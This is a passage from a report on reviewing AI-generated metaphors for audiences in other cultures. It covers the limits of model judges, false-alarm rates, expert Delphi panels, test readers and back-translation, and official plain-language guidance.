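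The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55, for an F1 of 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Judges were better at finding factual and grammatical mistakes than problems of connotation or missing context, but they improved when the prompt described these kinds of error and gave examples.

The measured precision may be too low, because a judge could find a real error that nobody noticed when the list was made. But earlier Gemini and GPT models helped compile the list, which may have favoured newer models from the same companies.

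An automated judge can also rank texts in roughly the right order but score them all too high or too low. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories set in their cultures. The judges' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo raters, at 0.82 to 0.89. But Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the judges gave scores in the 60s. A company that published every story the judges scored above 50 would have released stories that Xichangana raters considered poor.

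*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shift with the language of the text, in a consistent direction across models. A passing score that works in English may therefore be too lenient in a language with less online text. Companies would need to set a passing score for each language, using ratings from people who speak it.

### Why a second model may make the same mistake

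A model that judges metaphors may have learned from much the same text as the model that wrote them. If that text nearly always presents owls as wise, the writer will choose an owl to praise Dr Rao and the judge will approve it for the same reason. The judge's approval then adds little information, because neither model has learned that calling someone an owl in Hindi means calling them a fool.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested model judges on questions with known answers and found that they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves. As a result, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company. This suggests using a judge from another company, which may help in some cases. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated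 as judges from the same one, so switching companies doesn't make a judge independent.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The task involved logical relations such as contradiction, not metaphors. Errors could well overlap more on rare cultural knowledge, since every model would have had few chances to learn it.

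### False alarms when harmful metaphors are rare

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if few of the metaphors are harmful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated metaphors would insult or seriously mislead their readers. A checker that catches 80% of them will flag 16 and miss four. If it also flags 10% of the 980 harmless metaphors, that adds 98 false alarms. Only 14% of the 114 metaphors it flags are harmful.

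The same checker would look much better if 200 of the 1,000 metaphors were harmful. It would then flag 160 harmful metaphors and 80 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be correct. Developers who test a checker on a collection with many harmful examples can therefore overestimate how often its warnings will be correct in use.

Whether 114 flags are useful depends on how they are handled. If a person reviews them, the checker reduces the work by almost 90% but misses four harmful metaphors. If the system automatically deletes every flagged metaphor, readers lose about six harmless ones for every harmful one.

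A second checker with the same error rates could review the 114 flagged metaphors. If its errors were independent of the first checker's, it would reduce the false alarms from 98 to about 10, but it would also miss about three of the 16 harmful metaphors. Since models often make the same mistakes, the real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

Repetition makes it harder to predict how many harmful metaphors an automated checker will catch. If 20 harmful metaphors all compared a doctor to an owl, the checker might flag all of them or none, even if it caught 80% of harmful metaphors in general. But repetition also makes review easier, because a reviewer could judge the owl comparison once for each audience and reuse that decision.

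### Adapting a text to the user

An automatic system could also try to avoid the problem by inferring who the reader is and adapting the text. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with measurement units and currencies in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They wrote conversations containing clues about the user's country, such as a local shop or the format of a phone number, then asked models about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in a picture. A user in France, for example, should get a temperature in degrees Celsius.

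The best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue, and was almost always right after two. But the models were much less likely to use that country's units in their answers. For the larger models, most of this gap disappeared when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. This is a good reason to make the prediction for a named audience a separate step when reviewing metaphors.

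The study also tested expressions of time and quantity, such as "evening" and "a few", but not metaphors. Units are an easier case than metaphors because each country has a standard set. A user who mentions a shop in Delhi may have grown up speaking Tamil, and may not want Indian imagery at all. A metaphor based on a wrong guess about someone's background could also be insulting, whereas the wrong units are a small inconvenience.

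### Adding cultural knowledge

If a model lacks the relevant knowledge, developers can put it in the prompt. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements about what people in a country do and what usually follows. A chain of these statements might describe the steps from a marriage proposal to an Indonesian wedding. The researchers then gave relevant chains to three smaller models and asked for short stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt.

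For stories in English, the extra knowledge raised human ratings of cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country. Llama 3.1's Egyptian stories gained the most, rising from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Results were mixed for stories in the countries' own languages. Llama's Indonesian stories improved from 4.7 to 6.3, but its Arabic ones did not improve.

The raters judged how accurately a story reflected a country's traditions, customs and values, so they could have rated a story highly for the kind of clichés that Indian readers noticed in *TALES*. Native speakers who checked a sample of the graph's statements about weddings and deaths considered few of them stereotypical in most languages, but they considered 20% of the Japanese statements stereotypical.

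Tonga and colleagues did not test metaphors. Their graph includes traditional sayings as one of 65 subtopics, but most of the others are everyday matters such as breakfast and transport. Because GPT-4o generated the statements in the graph, they can help a weaker model but are unlikely to fill gaps in GPT-4o's own knowledge. A reviewer who wants to catch problems like the one with the owl metaphor would do better to collect connotations directly from Hindi speakers.

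### Steering figurative style

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested steering on metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm. Steering changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it processes a prompt. The researchers averaged the activations for figurative sentences in one language and subtracted the average for literal ones. They then added the resulting direction, which is associated with figurative language, to the model's activations for a prompt in another language.

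Across 408 combinations of model, language pair and type of figurative language, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended type from 12.1% to 20.4%. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm. Results also depended on the language. In Bengali, steering directions from other languages reduced one Qwen model's rate from 1.1% to 0.6%.

In one example, a direction calculated from German metaphors led a model to call a kitchen "the heart of the home" in English. That is a stock English phrase, so the direction seems to have made the model more figurative without bringing in German imagery. Steering also made the text less coherent on average. A judge model labeled each output as figurative or not, and a person who checked 800 English and Chinese outputs agreed with its labels 93.5% of the time. Nobody assessed whether the metaphors suited readers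 of the language.

For a review, subtracting the direction might be more useful than adding it, because subtraction could make a medical leaflet more literal from the beginning. However, Liu and colleagues' main experiments only added the direction. Even if subtraction worked, it would remove "sharp mind" as readily as the owl metaphor.

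## Review by panels and test readers

An automated check can flag "the owl of our team" for human review, but the reviewer may not know how patients in Delhi will take it. Organisations can also consult experts, ask readers what they understood, or have a second translator put a translation back into the original language. Almost all the evidence on these methods concerns wording written by people rather than AI.

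### A panel of experts in 27 countries

The most detailed example of a metaphor review concerns antibiotic resistance, which develops when bacteria change so that drugs no longer kill them. In *Developing public health risk messages about antibiotic resistance using metaphors*, Krockow, Jones and colleagues (2026) looked for metaphors that health campaigns anywhere could use to correct common misconceptions, such as the belief that antibiotics cure viral infections. People came up with the metaphors, but the researchers used Microsoft's Copilot to help refine some of the wording.

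The researchers collected the first ideas for metaphors in workshops. In Britain, 14 doctors and 15 members of the public took part in seven small workshops. In South Africa, 22 people joined one larger workshop, organised with a community group in Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town. The researchers removed duplicates and comparisons that didn't fit the facts, then sent 89 metaphors to a panel of 37 experts in explaining antibiotic resistance to the public. The experts worked in 27 countries and had 24 native languages between them.

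The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts rate items privately, see a summary of the other ratings and comments, and then rate again. They scored each metaphor from 1 to 9, considering how well it captured the facts, whether people of any culture would find it familiar, and whether it would encourage the right behaviour. As long as the panel did not disagree too much, a metaphor was classed as appropriate if its median score was at least 7, inappropriate if it was 3 or lower, and uncertain if it was in between. The experts also suggested more metaphors, which brought the total to 190. Of the 37 experts, 33 completed all three rounds.

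The panel agreed that 38 metaphors were appropriate, 59 were inappropriate and 64 were uncertain. It reached no clear consensus on the other 29. One of the highest-rated was "Using antibiotics for viruses is using the wrong key to unlock a door", with a median of 8. Most of the approved metaphors only just passed, with 31 of the 38 receiving a final median of exactly 7.

Some of the agreement may reflect the procedure. A metaphor that compared ignoring medical advice to climbing a dangerous mountain without a guide had a median of 4.5 in the second round, and the panel disagreed about it. In the third round, it scored 7 without disagreement. The doubters may have found the comments persuasive, or they may simply have moved towards the majority.

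The measure of disagreement also misses small groups of objectors because it depends on the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. If ten of the 37 experts gave a metaphor the lowest possible score and the other 27 all gave it an 8, the measure would show no disagreement. The metaphor would pass even if those ten were the only ones who knew that it was an insult in their region. A reviewer should therefore read the comments behind the low scores as well as the median.

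Those comments identified many problems that a single reviewer could have missed. The experts pointed out that "petrol" is called "gas" in some countries, that winter coats mean little in a hot climate, and that comparing bacteria to rebellious teenagers might stigmatise young people. They also objected to war metaphors, partly because these could alienate people who had lived through a war. However, British doctors and members of the public had suggested many war metaphors, and some of the experts admitted to using them because the public understood their urgency. The experts may have been right to object, but they were rejecting images that part of the intended audience had suggested.

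Krockow and colleagues have not yet tested whether the 38 metaphors help people understand antibiotic resistance. Approval also doesn't establish that the metaphors are scientifically accurate. Six of the approved metaphors warn against leaving a course of antibiotics unfinished, and one of them compares this to a half-weeded garden that grows back "even more resilient". Some of the experts thought it was outdated to say that stopping early directly causes resistance.

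### What a worldwide panel removes

The South African workshop produced more local metaphors than the British workshops did. Participants compared the invisibility of antibiotic resistance to an absent father, and stopping treatment early to living in a house without a roof. They suggested describing the misuse of antibiotics with an isiXhosa idiom that means hitting oneself on the lip with a rock. Krockow and colleagues report that few of these metaphors appealed to the international panel. The researchers had removed some that touched on sensitive cultural or political topics before the panel could rate them.

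The panel's instructions counted familiarity across cultures as a merit, so an expert in Brazil or Japan who followed them would have to mark down the idiom about the rock. But a campaign in Khayelitsha doesn't need metaphors that are familiar in Brazil or Japan, and local readers might find the idiom clearer and more memorable than a comparison with a key. Choosing only metaphors that everyone accepts can therefore exclude the ones that suit a particular community best.

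Some South African ideas survived. Participants in both countries independently compared misusing antibiotics to putting the wrong fuel in a car, and a version of this passed. "A half-constructed house with no roof" also passed. It resembles the South African image but describes an unfinished building project rather than a family exposed to the weather.

The panel approved some distinctly English expressions. One was a metaphor about a bad apple that "spoils the whole bushel", which comes from an English proverb and uses an old English measure. Another was "using a hammer to crack a peanut", which is similar to the British idiom about cracking a nut with a sledgehammer. Readers elsewhere can probably work out both images, so the panel may have chosen sensibly. But it worked entirely in English, and English idioms may seem universal to experts who use the language at work every day.

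Krockow and colleagues suggest that local campaigns use the same procedure to develop metaphors in their own languages. A company could keep one list of metaphors for worldwide use and separate lists for particular communities, with local readers deciding what goes on the local lists. An international panel could still warn that a metaphor will cause trouble elsewhere, but it shouldn't be able to veto text that only one community will read.

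### Asking readers what a phrase means

Experts can only predict what other people will understand. Survey researchers check people's understanding directly with cognitive interviews. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* describes these as giving draft questions to members of the target population and asking them to put their thinking into words. In *Development of a survey instrument to measure patient experience of integrated care*, researchers interviewed 20 patients at a San Francisco hospital this way to check whether they understood particular phrases as intended and whether any questions were offensive.

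The same approach should work for metaphors. An interviewer could show a patient in Delhi the leaflet and ask, "What does this sentence tell you about Dr Rao?" and then, "How do you think she would feel about it?" The first question tests the ground and the second the connotation. Asking whether the sentence is clear would be much less useful, because a reader who thinks it calls Dr Rao a fool may still find it clear.

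Interviews can reveal misreadings that no expert predicted, but a polite patient may hesitate to say that a clinic has insulted its own doctor by comparing her to an owl. Someone who answers "She is like an owl" has only repeated the metaphor, so the interviewer needs to ask what owls are like. People also read more carefully in an interview than in a waiting room, which could hide some mistakes and cause others.

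*The devil is in the detail*, an article on surveys in global health, emphasises that test readers must resemble the intended audience. This quickly becomes expensive when the audience speaks several languages. For a survey on women's empowerment in Ugandan agriculture cited in the article, researchers conducted 120 interviews, with 15 people from each of four language groups in each of two rounds.

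### Translating a text back

Back-translation is useful when the people responsible for a text can't read the language it will appear in. One translator puts the English leaflet into Hindi, another who hasn't seen the original puts the Hindi back into English, and the clinic compares the two English versions. This can expose a serious mistake. If a translator took the Danish phrase about a "sailing" house to mean that the household ran smoothly, the back-translation into Danish would describe an orderly home instead of a messy one.

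The owl, however, would pass this test. The first translator would write *ullu*, the second would write "owl", and the two English versions would match, even though the Hindi version may mean that Dr Rao is a fool. A literally translated idiom could pass Burkert and colleagues' automated version of the test in the same way.

A good translation can also look wrong when translated back. A Danish translator might replace "busy as a bee" with *myreflittig*, which would come back as "diligent as an ant". A reviewer who insisted on the bee would replace natural Danish with a copy of the English. Back-translation is therefore better at finding errors in factual statements than in figurative ones, and it can't replace readers of the translated text. It also doesn't apply when a model writes directly in English for people who speak another language at home.

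### How many readers are enough

The number of test readers needed depends on how common the misreading is. If a share p of the audience would make a particular mistake, the chance that none of n random readers would make it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one would is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a mistake that 10% of the audience would make, the chance with five readers is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. *Development of the Parental Experience with Care for Children with Serious Illnesses* used this formula to justify interviewing 12 parents, which gave a 72% chance of catching a problem that affected 10% of parents.

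| Share of the audience who misread | Chance with 5 readers | Chance with 12 readers | Chance with 29 readers | Readers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99% | Over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 95% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 44% | 149 |

Small groups of test readers are good at finding common misreadings. Of Littlemore's 18 Bangladeshi students, 16 missed their lecturer's doubts about "top-down, bottom-up" assessment, so two or three similar readers would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Rare misreadings are much harder to find. Even if 29 test readers all understand a metaphor, it could still mislead nearly one reader in ten.

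In practice, researchers often interview fewer people than this. *Development and pre-testing of the Patient Engagement In Research Scale (PEIRS)* reports that cognitive interviewing has no agreed minimum and usually involves 5 to 15 people per round. *The devil is in the detail* reports that a total of 20 to 25 people over three rounds seemed enough to find most problems. But if researchers change a metaphor after each round, only the last group tests the final version. With 24 readers split equally over three rounds, that group has eight people. If 10% of readers would misread the metaphor in a particular way, there is a 57% chance that the group includes at least one of them.

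The formula also assumes that the interviewer notices every misreading. If interviewers noticed only half, the chance of finding a misreading that 10% of readers make would fall from 95% to 77% with 29 readers, and reaching 95% would take 59 readers. Each audience also needs its own readers. A company that publishes in 15 languages would need 435 readers, 29 for each language, though each reader could check many metaphors.

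The calculation treats the readers as a random sample, which they rarely are. Twenty-nine students from one university in Delhi may all know the English image of the wise owl. In *Assessing the application of non-pharmacological interventions for people with dementia*, researchers who tested a questionnaire for German nursing homes considered the variety of their interviewees more important than the number. They also followed the survey methodologist Gordon Willis, who argues that counting the interviews in which a problem occurs isn't enough to judge it. If one patient takes praise for a doctor as an insult, that may be enough reason to change the sentence.

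### Official advice on figurative language

The simplest way to avoid a misreading is to write literally, and official guidance often recommends this. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes international guidelines for making websites accessible to people with disabilities. Under one criterion in the current guidelines, websites should help readers find the meaning of idioms and jargon, for example through a glossary. The criterion belongs to the strictest of three levels, so a website can meet the other two without it. W3C's guide to the criterion, *Understanding SC 3.1.3 Unusual Words (Level AAA)*, still encourages writers to meet it when they present specialised information to non-specialists, as a clinic often does.

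The next version of the guidelines may mention metaphors by name. Under a draft that W3C (2026) published in September, informational text would need an explanation or an unambiguous alternative wherever it uses non-literal language. Poetic, scriptural, artistic and expressive texts would be exempt. The requirement is supplemental, so a website could conform without meeting it. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, the standard is a few years from completion.

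An early version of the test, in W3C's *Non-literal language explained*, has a reviewer check that each figurative phrase comes with an explanation or a literal alternative. This would help readers who don't recognise an image. But the leaflet would pass once it explained that the owl stands for wisdom, even if some patients still associated owls with foolishness.

Literal replacements can also go wrong. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* advises writers to avoid metaphors and similes unless they explain them, and to check that a literal replacement keeps the meaning clear. Its own example replaces "experiencing cold feet" with "experiencing anxiety disorders", but someone with cold feet is having second thoughts, which is not a medical condition. A company that uses a model to make its texts more literal should review the replacements too.

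Government style guides are often stricter. Content for GOV.UK, the British government's website, has to be in plain English, and *Use clear language* notes that the site's readers include people abroad and people whose first language isn't English. The site's *A to Z style guide* advises against metaphors because "they do not say what you actually mean" and slow readers down. It advises against "drive", for example, because people can drive vehicles but not schemes. Digital.govt.nz's *Words to avoid and specialist words* also tells New Zealand government writers to avoid metaphors.

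Nobody could follow such a rule completely. *Always avoid metaphors*, a paper on the 2013 version of the British guide, found that 35 of the 37 words on the guide's general list of words to avoid were metaphorical, although the guide had a separate list for metaphors. The current guide still has both lists, with "tackle" on the general one and "drive" among the metaphors. A model told to avoid metaphors might be just as inconsistent and remove only the obvious ones.

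The claim about speed is also doubtful for familiar phrases. The Australian Government Style Manual advises writers to replace "in light of" with "in response to" because the first is an idiom. But Keysar and colleagues' reading-time experiments suggest that fluent readers understand stock metaphors without first working out the literal meaning, so "in light of" probably doesn't slow them down. The advice makes more sense for people still learning English. Digital NSW's *Writing for inclusivity* recommends avoiding idioms for readers whose first language isn't English, and testing content with the audience where possible.

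W3C's design pattern suggests a more practical approach, which is to start with headings, labels, instructions, error messages and anything that could affect a reader's rights or wellbeing. A metaphor adds little to a dosage instruction and could cause harm if misread. The risk is smaller in an explanation of why antibiotics don't work on viruses, where a good comparison may help.

### AI-written analogies in a Chinese high school

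The best evidence on what AI-written comparisons add to an explanation comes from science lessons. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave 49 first-year students at a Chinese high school a 20-question multiple-choice test on four physics and biology concepts they hadn't studied. Every student received textbook explanations, and one group also received analogies written by GPT-4o. The researchers had generated more analogies than they needed and kept the best.

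The analogies seemed to improve understanding, especially in biology, but they could also make students overconfident. Shao and colleagues concluded that students need a teacher's guidance to use them well. Any explanatory metaphor could cause the same overconfidence, because a reader who feels that a comparison makes sense may stop looking for where it breaks down.

The second part of the study covered 12 lessons over a week. Two teachers selected and edited GPT-4o's analogies before using them with one class, and taught another class without analogies. The teachers were able to revise the analogies to their satisfaction, and the suggestions inspired some new ones. Shao and colleagues report positive feedback in class and better homework.

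This seems to be the closest documented case of people reviewing a model's figurative language before an audience sees it. It shows that teachers can do such a review as part of their normal preparation, but not how much the review helped, because no class received the unedited analogies. The teachers also knew their students and taught at the same school, so they were much better placed than a company writing for strangers in another country.

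Other examples are less direct. Attia and colleagues had a native speaker correct GPT-4.1's sentences when preparing their test of Egyptian idioms. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Educational Potential in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, clinicians and patients judged the quality of the information in ChatGPT's answers to eight common questions, but not the metaphors. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have asked a panel or test readers from several cultures to review metaphors that a model invented and reported which ones failed.

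### Conversations that nobody can check first

A clinic can correct a leaflet before printing it, so every patient reads the same approved text. No panel can approve a chatbot's answers in advance, because the chatbot writes a new one for each user, who may read it within seconds. A company therefore has to rely on partial substitutes for panel review.

A company can review a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission. The formula for test readers also applies here. If one answer in 1,000 contains a metaphor that seriously misleads its reader, a sample of 300 answers has only a 26% chance of including one, and the company would need to review 2,995 for a 95% chance. It could improve its odds by choosing more conversations about health or legal rights, and more that an automated checker has flagged. It should still include some unflagged conversations to find errors the checker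 misses.

Companies can do some of this work before release. Because models repeat themselves so often, a company could ask its model for the same explanation 50 times, as researchers do in their audits, and have local readers interpret the most common metaphors. In Chang and colleagues' audit, this would have turned up the clay pot almost immediately. Readers would only need to test a short list, although the model could still produce an unusual metaphor later.

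Another substitute is to put a list of approved metaphors in the prompt, such as the 38 from Krockow and colleagues' panel, and instruct the model to use no others. But the model might extend an approved metaphor in ways that no one reviewed. The panel accepted "Weeds resist weed killer—bacteria resist antibiotics", which a model might extend by describing a patient's body as a neglected garden, and that sounds like blame. A comparison with a half-extinguished fire could also upset someone who has just lost their home in a fire. Inserting the approved sentences word for word would prevent the first problem but not the second. Approval in English also doesn't extend to other languages, and Krockow and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their metaphors would work in translation.

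User reports are easy to collect, but they reveal offence more reliably than misunderstanding, because someone who mistakes bad news for good sees no reason to complain. If chatbot users notice their own misreadings as rarely as the international students in Britain did, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that they understand.

A chatbot could instead ask users to repeat important advice in their own words, as an interviewer would. This might reveal that a patient has taken an "impressive" x-ray as good news. But the model would have to recognise the misreading from the reply, and a model that hasn't learned the Hindi connotation of "owl" may fail to infer why the patient now distrusts Dr Rao.

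People who help patients in person may be better placed to notice when a patient has misunderstood. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, who support Spanish speakers in the American health system by interpreting, accompanying them to appointments and helping with technology. The navigators saw ways for AI to support this work, but the interviews also raised the risk that it would reduce human contact. A hospital that replaced its navigators with a chatbot could lose the people most likely to notice a misunderstanding. This remains a prediction, because the navigators were responding to illustrated scenarios rather than a working system.
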